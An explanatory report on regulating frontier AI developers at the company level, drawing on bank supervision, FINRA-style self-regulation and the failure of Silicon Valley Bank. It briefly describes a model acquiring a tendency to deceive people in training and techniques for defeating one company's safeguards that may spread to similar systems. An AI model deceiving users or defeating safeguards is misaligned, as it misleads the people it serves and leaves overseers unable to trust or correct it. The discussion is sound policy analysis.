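# Bank supervision and systemically important institutions as precedents for regulating frontier AI developers

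## Why some AI proposals regulate the company, and what they take from finance

Entity-based regulation applies rules to a firm because of what the firm is or does as a whole, regardless of which products it sells. Banks are regulated this way. Several writers on AI policy want to regulate frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) in the same way, and they cite financial regulation as the precedent.

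Any law regulating AI needs a trigger, which is a test for what the law covers. A legislature can apply its rules to an AI model, meaning the trained software; to particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending; or to the company that builds the model. This choice determines who must do the paperwork and, less obviously, which dangers officials will learn about.

### Models, uses or companies

Most model triggers count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops on frontier AI rules held by two Washington research centres, gave the main reasons. Among models of the same type, capability is closely correlated with training compute, which is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempts small developers. Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues added in *The California Report on Frontier AI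 Policy* (2025) that developers can estimate the figure before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to write safety plans and take reasonable care against mass casualties and damage above $500 million.

For some years, a training-compute threshold identified which companies to regulate almost as well as it identified which models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that capability came from ever larger training runs, which only a few large companies could afford, so governments could target those companies and spare everyone else.

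One argument for regulating how people use AI is that the harm happens when they use it. The investment firm a16z, which has a stake in the debate because it backs AI start-ups, compares AI to a hammer: the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but has no separate rules for how hammers are made. Rules about outcomes may also stay useful longer than rules about tools. A commentary in Tech Policy Press points out that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, was passed before algorithms were common in medicine but still limits what AI tools may do with patient records.

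But the hammer analogy assumes that the harm comes from someone misusing the tool. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that some of the most worrying risks do not begin with the user. A model that tends to deceive people acquires that tendency in training, and the customer who later deploys it has little chance of noticing and may even be the victim. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulating uses is less burdensome. HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that contributes to employment decisions. It defined "decision" so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

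### The argument for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but argue that training compute is becoming a worse one. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released the first versions of o1, a model trained to reason before answering that performs better the longer it computes on each question. That extra computing happens after training, so a training threshold does not count it. The small version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the SB 1047 threshold and still beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

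Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for the next, restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, or let a model go on learning after release. A statute can specify whether the compute for each of these counts toward the total, but two states may set different rules, and a developer near the threshold will prefer whichever rule keeps it below. Toner and Fist warned of this, citing bank customers who split large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

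Later writers mostly accept this criticism of compute thresholds but don't draw the same conclusion. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier capability from below a training threshold (fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using a lot of compute when the model runs), but would keep the threshold as a first screen. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, still calls training compute a "workable proxy", provided that definitions continue to be updated. The argument therefore shows that compute is not enough to support a whole regime, but leaves room for using it to decide which developers to examine. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for a hybrid, in which training one sufficiently large model brings the entire company under the law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already combine a compute threshold with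 a test of company revenue, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

A law could also target the dangerous property itself, such as a model's persistent tendency to deceive, rather than a proxy for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for that property. This is a serious drawback when governments depend on developers for most of what they know about frontier AI.

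Another argument for regulating the company is that some risks are not properties of any model, so rules about models would miss them even if capability could be measured perfectly. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. An employee may sabotage the systems that the company relies on for safety. Management may quietly abolish the committee that was meant to prevent both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies. They also describe how an auditor could find nothing wrong with a well-defended public product but miss the poorly defended servers that hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards.

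Rules aimed at models or products also miss internal deployment, a company's use of its own models for its own work. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that sets a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The danger depends partly on the model and partly on the staff, strategies and other software around it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adds that companies often use their most capable versions internally before they release anything, while product rules apply mainly at release.

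Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast finance with medicines. Drug law regulates each drug individually. Drug development is slow, its methods change little from year to year, and ordinarily nothing the manufacturer does after a tablet leaves the factory will make it more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI system is more like a bank account than a tablet. Its developer can change the model's filters, instructions or tools, and Brundage and colleagues observe that even modest changes of this sort can alter the risk while the model stays the same. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly criticizes certifying AI before release as "a regulatory instinct borrowed from consumer products".

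The contrast is weaker for models that anyone can download. Later failures at the developer cannot change the copies already on other people's machines, so in that respect a downloaded model is rather like the tablet.

Company triggers also face objections. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues advise against the customary ones, such as headcount. These may miss a small developer with an influential model, as they think the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, and may catch a huge firm in another industry that is only trying AI out. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger based on annual spending on AI research, with $1 billion as an illustration. This would exclude the huge firm but still miss a capable developer that spends little, and they concede that company rules would no longer be enough if dangerous capabilities spread far behind the frontier. They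 are less worried about firms splitting up to stay under the limit, because banking law has long had tests of common control to prevent this.

They propose a structure for regulation but leave the duties open. The duties could be as light as regular disclosure or as heavy as the constant inspection of nuclear plants; in between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Disclosure is simpler to organize by company, because a model-based rule must define when a modified model counts as a new one, whereas a company can report at intervals on whatever it is training, storing or running. They also think other rules should accompany those for companies, as in finance, where consumer protection laws cover particular products. Financial regulators themselves have long disputed whether to regulate entities or activities.

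### Why finance regulates the firm

If a bank has $100 billion of assets, mostly loans and bonds, it might have funded them with $92 billion from depositors and $8 billion from its owners. The owners' share is the bank's capital. Capital is a source of funding, not a reserve of cash in the vault, and it protects depositors because losses fall on the owners first.

| $ billion | At the start | After a 5% loss | After an 8% loss |
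|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 95 | 92 |
| Deposits owed | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Owners' capital | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Capital as a share of assets | 8% | 3.2% | 0% |

A 5% fall in the value of the bank's assets wipes out five-eighths of the owners' stake, though the bank can still cover every deposit. An 8% fall leaves the owners with nothing. Any further loss falls on the depositors, or on whoever has guaranteed their deposits.

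Depositors have good reason not to wait for that. Suppose that after the 5% loss the bank has $10 billion in cash and $85 billion in loans and bonds, and that nervous depositors ask for $30 billion. The bank pays out its cash and must raise the other $20 billion by selling loans quickly. If buyers pay only 85 cents on the dollar, it has to sell about $23.5 billion of loans, and the $3.5 billion it loses on the sale is more than the $3 billion of capital it had left. The remaining depositors now have claims of $62 billion on assets worth about $61.5 billion, so the rushed sale has made a solvent bank insolvent. Since the first depositors to withdraw got all their money, joining the run was sensible even for a depositor who thought the loans were sound.

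Deposit insurance calms such runs, but it also gives insured depositors little reason to care what the bank does with their money, so they keep funding banks that take excessive risks. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gives this moral hazard as a traditional ground for bank regulation in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026). If the weakened bank, before any run, took a bet with equal chances of winning or losing $6 billion, its owners would either gain $6 billion or lose the $3 billion they have left. Their average gain would be $1.5 billion, even though the bet's overall expected value is zero. If the bet failed, the insurer and any uninsured depositors would cover the other $3 billion.

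The damage also spreads beyond the bank and its insurer. Tarullo describes several ways it spreads: firms that had lent to the failed bank take losses, investors pull their money from banks that look similar, and hurried sales push down the price of assets that other banks hold. If enough banks weaken together, sound businesses cannot borrow and a recession deepens. A bank's owners bear only a small part of this damage, so they take too little account of it.

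These are the reasons for prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep a financial firm sound. Nobody can observe the risk these rules try to limit. Tarullo writes that an environmental agency can measure the soot from a chimney, but no official can check whether a bank is running a 1% risk of failure. Regulators therefore set limits on things they can observe. A capital requirement is the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners. A liquidity requirement obliges the bank to keep enough cash, or assets it can sell quickly without a loss, to meet withdrawals. With $30 billion of cash, the bank in the example would not have had to sell any loans.

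These numbers are also proxies, and banks learn to work around them. Under the first international capital rules, a promise to lend for up to one year required no capital, while a longer promise did, so banks wrote a great many promises that ran for just under a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan find much the same weakness in compute thresholds. Financial regulators kept the numbers and relied on officials inside the banks to notice when the numbers were misleading.

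Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can see a firm's internal information and use judgment in demanding changes. Banks need it more than most firms do. A bank's accounts show an outsider how much it has lent on commercial property but not how carefully it chose the borrowers, and bad loans may appear sound for years. A bank can also move money into a new line of business far faster than a manufacturer can refit a factory.

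Even a well-supervised bank can add to a danger that doesn't show in its own accounts. If twenty banks hold the same bonds and all have to sell in the same week, each may fail because of risks that looked tolerable when each bank was considered alone. Macroprudential regulation is prudential regulation aimed at risks that build up across the financial system. One of its tools is stricter treatment of the firms whose failure would do the most harm to others. Mehta sees a parallel in AI, where a technique for defeating one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review.

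### What the AI proposals borrow

AI proposals take three elements from this apparatus, the first of which is supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills presents supervision as the approach that might best manage the risks while leaving room for innovation. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, identifies it by officials' powers to gather information and their wide discretion in what they do with it.

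The second is internal controls, the offices and procedures through which a firm manages its own risks. Examples include written risk protocols, independent auditors, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's chief risk officer. Controls and supervision work together in banking. In a speech published by the BIS, an international institution owned by central banks, the speaker describes one form of supervision as "meta-regulation", in which officials work through a firm's own management, systems and processes.

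The third is designation, an official decision that a firm matters so much to the wider system that stricter rules should apply to it. Mehta proposes a class of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" for laboratories whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences across the AI sector. The strictness of the rules would depend on the laboratory's overall footprint, not on any single model.

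## Bank supervision and the proposals to apply it to AI developers

Two agencies usually supervise a large US banking group. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent company, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises the bank itself if it holds a national charter. In 2014 each of the eight largest and most important groups had a Federal Reserve team of 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on it. The OCC tends to station examiners at the bank, while British supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

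### A supervisory year

At the start of the year, the team plans which parts of the bank to examine. It then spends most of its time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that a large bank files on its business lines and risk controls. Examiners also meet people throughout the bank, from directors to specialists, and ask questions that aren't on any form, such as how a manager came to feel comfortable with a decision.

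Suppose the spring reports show that lending on office buildings has grown by a third in a year. The team opens a targeted examination. Examiners review a sample of loan files, interview the lending officers, and discover that the bank has been renewing loans without checking what the buildings are now worth. The bank still meets its capital requirement, and no regulation limits how fast its office lending may grow. The examiners can nevertheless issue a supervisory finding (a "matter requiring attention" in US practice) that describes the weakness and requires the bank to fix it. They may also examine office lending at several banks at once. Supervisors turned to these "horizontal" examinations after the 2008 crisis, when critics complained that supervisors had missed risks shared across banks by studying them one at a time.

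The team also grades the bank. The standard scale runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Federal Reserve has a separate scale for the largest banking groups. The bank is not allowed to publish its grades or the team's findings. Secrecy encourages bankers to be frank and avoids starting a run on a bank that gets a bad grade. A bad grade can still raise the bank's deposit insurance premium and delay a merger.

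If the bank does not fix the problem, the agency can use its formal powers. It can issue a cease-and-desist order against an "unsafe or unsound" practice or a breach of law, fine the bank or individuals, and remove officers. The bank can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal to a federal court, though most banks consent to the order instead. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, the Federal Reserve ordered the company in February 2018 to stop growing until it improved its governance and controls. The restriction lasted more than seven years. In 2020 the OCC banned Wells Fargo's former chief executive, John Stumpf, from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million.

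Before 1966, officials had few options between a private reprimand and measures that would probably close the bank, such as ending its deposit insurance. Since closing a bank causes much of the harm that supervision is meant to prevent, bankers could reasonably doubt that officials would use these measures. The Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966 let the agencies issue cease-and-desist orders and gave them wider powers to remove officers. A second statute, in 1978, added civil fines, allowed orders against individuals, and let the agencies remove officers for continuing disregard of a bank's safety, where the 1966 act had required personal dishonesty. These intermediate remedies also strengthened informal requests, because bankers now knew that an order could plausibly follow.

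The Federal Reserve has described supervision as making sure that banks comply with the rules. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta, 2025) rejects this description. The office loans show why, since the examiners' objection did not depend on any breach of the rules. In the paper's account, bankers manage risk from day to day, but the government holds the residual risk, meaning the losses that remain after private parties have borne theirs. Deposit insurance made the government's commitment to bear those losses definitive in the 1930s. Supervision, on this view, is the continuing negotiation over who is responsible for what. No government has insured the public against the failures of a frontier AI developer in this way, so an AI supervisor would need some other basis for its authority.

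### The case for supervising AI developers

Wills argues for supervision on the grounds that AI could cause serious harm and officials know too little about it. Under his proposal, a statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would receive regular reports on safety measures and test results, and could sit in on internal meetings and request more information. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They would also learn about new capabilities before the public did, and about how a company was using AI in its own work.

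In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills does not recommend supervision for every industry. He sets three conditions: no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve the goal. AI's rapid change supports the first condition, since a detailed rule may be obsolete by the time it takes effect, and the scale of the possible harm supports the second. The third is harder to satisfy. Bank examiners know a good deal about how loans go bad, but there is no agreed way yet to measure whether a frontier model is safe. Wills would reply that governments acquire such knowledge through supervision. That is a good reason to start by giving supervisors access to information, but a weaker reason to let inexperienced officials veto releases.

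A more demanding version of the idea is called dedicated continuous supervision. Each developer would have its own team of supervisors, as the biggest banks do, and the team would receive information all year, whether or not the company was about to release anything. Developers can prepare more easily for a fixed test than for officials who can ask for any document at any time. Periodic examinations can also miss a danger that develops between them, for instance when a company uses a powerful new model for its own research.

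Such close supervision is expensive and makes sense only where accidents would do great harm and there are few firms to supervise. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and eight banking groups in the Federal Reserve's most intensive programme. Advocates of the approach estimate that three to six US companies work at the AI frontier. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, those companies would need between 45 and 120 dedicated supervisors.

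### Pay, capture, discretion and secrecy

Hiring those people would be difficult. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a first-rate AI engineer at about $1 million a year. At that rate, the teams would cost $45 million to $120 million a year. The industry could easily afford this, but Congress does not let civil servants earn such salaries. Wills argues that government can offer public service and real decision-making authority instead of money. Banking gives some support for a compromise, since the OCC charges banks for its costs and sets salaries outside the ordinary civil service scale, though these are still far below $1 million.

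Regulatory capture occurs when regulators come to serve the interests of the firms they oversee. It may be material, as when an examiner is lenient with a future employer, or cultural, as when years of daily contact lead an examiner to think like the firm's managers. Supervision makes both worse, because examiners have wide discretion and exercise it out of public view. Bank and nuclear regulators have developed defences, such as moving examiners to another firm at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job with a firm they supervised, having outsiders review their work, and dividing responsibility among overlapping agencies.

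Some of these defences conflict with the case for dedicated teams. Rotation removes examiners just as they have come to know a firm, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it would usually move them to a direct rival. A long waiting period would deter the engineers the agency most needs. The conflict is tolerable in banking because there are thousands of experienced examiners to draw on, but there is no such pool for AI.

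Discretion can also be arbitrary. Conti-Brown and Vanatta quote Randal Quarles, a former Federal Reserve vice chair for supervision, who said that discretionary supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy". A bank may contest a formal order in court, but most supervision is informal, and few banks contest informal findings. To guard against arbitrariness, Wills would have officials start with guidance and escalate only if they must, and would limit their mandate to the most serious risks.

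U.S. officials have already exercised discretion over AI without a supervisory system. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic did not restore until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice. Both companies thought the measures too strict for the risk, according to Yang Chen's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. As in banking before 1966, officials used a drastic measure with few established steps leading up to it.

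Supervisors of AI developers would also hold secrets worth stealing. A bank may lose depositors if its confidential grade leaks, but someone who steals a model's weights can keep using the model indefinitely. A sensible precaution would be for officials to examine models at the developer's offices and take no copies. This would protect the weights, but officials would still learn a great deal about the company's methods and weaknesses.

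### What outsiders can learn without legal powers

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, already does part of a supervisor's job with the developers' permission. For a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it notes.

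This kind of access lets a reviewer contradict a developer. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also relied on unpublished internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

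The most informative case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Supervisors would want to know this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore largely have to trust METR's judgment.

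Bank examiners also keep their evidence secret, and a supervisor might well have agreed to the same redactions. More importantly, METR, unlike a bank supervisor, can examine only what a developer agrees to show it, and its finding that a report is inadequate creates no legal duty. After an earlier pilot with Anthropic in 2025, METR conceded that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

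From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, supervised five Wall Street investment banks under a voluntary programme. By late September 2008 one of the banks had failed, two had agreed to takeovers, and two had converted into bank holding companies. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work".

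### A FINRA for AI

Many people who want binding oversight of AI propose a self-regulatory organization (SRO) rather than an ordinary government agency. An SRO is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Broker-dealers must join and fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

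Thomas suggested an AI version in April 2026. In June Google published a similar plan for a body it called a "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Independent technical experts would review models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for cyber and biological dangers. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator answering to the SEC. Claims Journal reprinted the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan did not specify what the regulator would test or what the SEC would do.

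Thomas gives the most detailed design for a self-regulatory organization (SRO). Membership would be compulsory for any company maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and the supervising agency, not the members, would update that threshold. He would have the Commerce Department supervise the SRO, building on its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because the SEC has no expertise in cyber or biological threats. SRO staff would audit developers from the selection of training data onward, and models would have to pass safety tests before use, even inside the company. A developer could appeal a decision to the SRO's board, then to the agency, then to a federal court.

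The agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate, so that the SRO couldn't stop after writing a few easy rules. The agency would also have to approve every rule, since constitutional doctrine does not let a private body make binding law alone. Thomas would fund the SRO through a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could threaten its budget. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who could be required to hold a licence from the SRO to sign off on evaluations. The licence would give them a professional standing that didn't depend on their employer.

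Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures, but says it has never done so. The OCC already has some of these features, since it charges fees and has its own pay scale. His better argument is that an SRO would be more independent of the president. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, whereas only the SRO's board could remove its members. That independence would be incomplete, because the president would still control the agency that approved the SRO's rules and budget.

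The obvious danger of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is that developers would control their own regulator. The April proposal, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, responds that technology companies already shape policy through opaque lobbying, and that an SRO would replace this with a formal process that includes government and outsiders. Thomas also proposes that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. FINRA's board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

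FINRA's history makes it difficult to rely on a public majority on the board. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq market properly and that the traders it was meant to police had unduly influenced it. That case led to the requirement for independent representation on its board. On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that it no longer owns Nasdaq, that its professional staff control enforcement decisions, and that the SEC still oversees it. Those are real changes, but an AI statute would have to fix the composition of the board for a public majority to survive later requests like this one.

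In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) draws on the history of finance to argue that an SRO can be part of AI regulation but must never replace public oversight. He also argues that policymakers should avoid a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, wants workers and civil society to take part as well. Much of this objection is to self-regulation without public oversight, so it applies less to Thomas's proposal, in which the agency could overrule its SRO and punish developers directly. It applies more to a plan that leaves the agency's role vague, as the Bessent plan did.

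The balance between the two bodies may also shift over time. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, recounts that in 1975 Congress responded to the failings of self-regulation in the securities industry by giving the SEC more power to review and change SRO rules and to enforce the law directly. An AI SRO might also lose power to a government regulator and end up as its technical arm. Those who share Steele's worries would see that as an improvement, but it would weaken the case for creating a private body to escape political control.

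Officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for companies that build state-of-the-art models, but the plan had stalled by December 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. A signed order would accomplish only part of what Thomas wants. He thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary SRO and make federal contracts depend on meeting its standards, but only Congress could compel developers to join and make the rules binding.

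## Firm-wide risk controls and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners can check only a small part of what a large bank does, so US rules also set out how the bank must monitor itself. Most of these duties are in Regulation YY, which the Federal Reserve wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Its stricter standards apply to banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets.

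### Who checks whom

Bankers call the usual arrangement the "three lines" model. The lenders and traders who take risks are responsible for managing them. A separate risk staff sets limits, challenges the lenders' and traders' assumptions, and reports breaches. Internal auditors test whether both groups are doing their jobs, and they report to the board's audit committee so that the managers they criticize cannot suppress their findings.

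The chief risk officer heads the risk staff. Regulation YY requires this officer to have managed risk at a large, complex firm. The officer must also report both to the chief executive and to a risk committee of the board, so the chief executive can't keep bad news from the directors. The risk committee must have an independent chair, meet at least quarterly and approve the firm's main risk policies. The board also decides how much risk the bank may take, usually by setting numerical limits.

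Stress tests show whether the bank could survive bad conditions. In a liquidity stress test, the bank assumes that depositors withdraw some share of their money, then works out whether it could raise enough cash. Regulation YY requires it to hold enough liquid assets to cover the 30-day outflow projected in its own test. The bank chooses many of the assumptions, so it can improve the result without raising any cash. The Federal Reserve runs a separate test of large banks' capital, using its own scenarios and models.

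### A well-capitalized bank with a hidden loss

Silicon Valley Bank served technology and life-science start-ups and their investors. During the technology boom, these customers deposited the money they had raised, and the bank's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, compared with 29% for all banks. These figures come from *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, which also compares the bank with other US banks that had more than $100 billion in assets, excluding the very largest.

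| At the end of 2022 | Silicon Valley Bank | Other large banks |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured share of deposits | 94% | 41% |
| Securities as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Share of securities classed as held to maturity | 78% | 42% |
| Core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 12% | 10% |

Most of the securities were long-term bonds backed by mortgages and guaranteed by the government or its agencies. They were unlikely to default, but their market value fell when interest rates rose, because new bonds paid more. The bonds classed as held to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in rates would cut their value by about 6.2%, or about $5.6 billion on roughly $91 billion of bonds.

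Accounting rules let a bank carry such bonds at cost as long as it intends to keep them. Silicon Valley Bank therefore reported about $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but Tarullo cites an estimate that at market prices the figure was minus $3 billion. Higher rates also help a bank whose depositors accept low interest, which might have offset some of the loss if the depositors had stayed.

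### What the bank's controls missed

The bank measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. One measure estimated how a change in rates would affect its interest income over the next year, and it suggested that higher rates would be good for profits. The other estimated the effect on the value of the bank's assets minus its liabilities. The bank had been breaching its own limits on this second measure on and off since 2017.

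The board's firm-wide limits covered only interest income. The board's risk committee received reports of breaches of other limits, but, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, there is no evidence that the full board did. (SVBFG was the bank's parent company.) In April 2022, managers responded to the breaches by assuming that depositors would keep their money in the bank for longer. Long-lived deposits offset long-lived bonds in the model, so the measured risk fell even though the bank had not sold any bonds. Between March and July, the bank also removed the hedges that protected its income against rising rates.

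After examiners criticized it, Silicon Valley Bank introduced a tougher liquidity stress test in 2022 and repeatedly failed it. At the end of August the 30-day shortfall was about $18 billion. In October managers changed two assumptions, which reduced the amount the test required by about $13 billion. The reviewers could not establish the managers' intent. Managers were also arranging more ways to borrow, but had not finished by March 2023.

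Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer from April to December 2022. The previous officer left after supervisors and the bank had both concluded that the officer lacked the experience for a firm of that size. A committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the department in the meantime.

The vacancy made matters worse but cannot explain the failure, since the limit breaches began years earlier. In a May 2022 letter, later published by the state's bank regulator (California DFPI, 2023), supervisors noted that the risk committee had held no private sessions with the chief risk officer, and that the risk staff either lacked authority or had not used it effectively. Internal auditors had reported bad data and weak governance in the interest-rate models since December 2020, but did not have the standing to make managers fix these problems. The bank's limits, stress tests and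 audits had each shown part of the danger, but nobody with power over the business changed its course.

### What supervisors saw but did not force the bank to fix

Supervisors also missed some of the danger. They rated the bank's liquidity "Strong" in May 2021, relying on measures that treated its large uninsured deposits as stable. They noticed the interest-rate breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but issued no formal finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022. A single examiner might have two or three weeks to cover interest rates, investments and liquidity. After the bank joined the large-bank programme, its new supervisory team postponed a full interest-rate examination until the third quarter of 2023.

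Supervisors did see other problems. In November 2021 the team issued six supervisory findings on liquidity, including unrealistic stress-test assumptions and inadequate plans for emergency funding. In May 2022 it issued three more, on the board, the risk programme and internal audit, and marked them all for immediate attention. By the time the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*.

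Supervisors could have done much more with these findings. The 30-day liquidity shortfall appeared to break Regulation YY, but supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational" and did not order the bank to raise cash at once. They could have cited the vacant chief risk officer post as a violation, but decided against it because the bank was looking for a replacement. They did not downgrade any of the bank's ratings until August 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required improvements, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

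The Federal Reserve blamed part of the delay on its own policies. In 2018 it had raised the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion of assets, which postponed closer scrutiny of the bank by at least three years. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank was growing, and staff felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. Even after the bank crossed the new threshold in 2021, its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024 because of long transition periods.

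Under the rules in force before 2019, Silicon Valley Bank would have had about 9% fewer liquid assets than required in December 2022, and its reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower. That $1.9 billion is small beside the roughly $18 billion gap between its reported equity and the market-value estimate. The old rules would have given a warning and might have led managers to change the balance sheet, but the extra capital alone would not have covered the loss.

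Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, gave a different explanation in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023). He argued that examiners had been assertive enough but had focused on compliance processes, governance and minor risks instead of the bank's finances. The record partly supports him, because the 2021 findings dealt with how the bank managed its liquidity, while supervisors still considered the liquidity itself adequate. But governance was important at this bank, because managers could relax the assumptions of a test they were failing.

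On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. California closed the bank that morning. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* shows that First Republic, which failed soon after Silicon Valley Bank, lost 57% of its deposits over one to two weeks.

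No stress test at the time came close to this. When supervisors questioned the bank's assumptions in early 2023, the worst case they considered added $27 billion of withdrawals over 30 days. Better controls would have had to make the bank reduce its exposure earlier, in 2021 or 2022.

### Why Tarullo expects more such failures

Tarullo argues that supervision is prone to failures like this even under officials who want it to be strict. Capital and liquidity rules are only proxies for the risk of failure, so supervisors are supposed to notice when a bank follows the rules but defeats their purpose. Noticing this takes judgment, which supervisors' working conditions discourage.

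When an agency's leaders draw up a list of priorities, a supervisor who works through it is doing what the agency wants and has some protection if a bank later fails for another reason. Pursuing a danger that isn't on the list leaves the supervisor less time for the list and may require asking superiors for an enforcement action, which they may refuse. If the bank hears about the refusal, it may take the supervisor less seriously. Tarullo has asked supervisors about this informally over the years, and they generally told him that a bank's failure is unlikely and distant, while the damage to a career is immediate. Strict leaders can make the problem worse by adding to the list.

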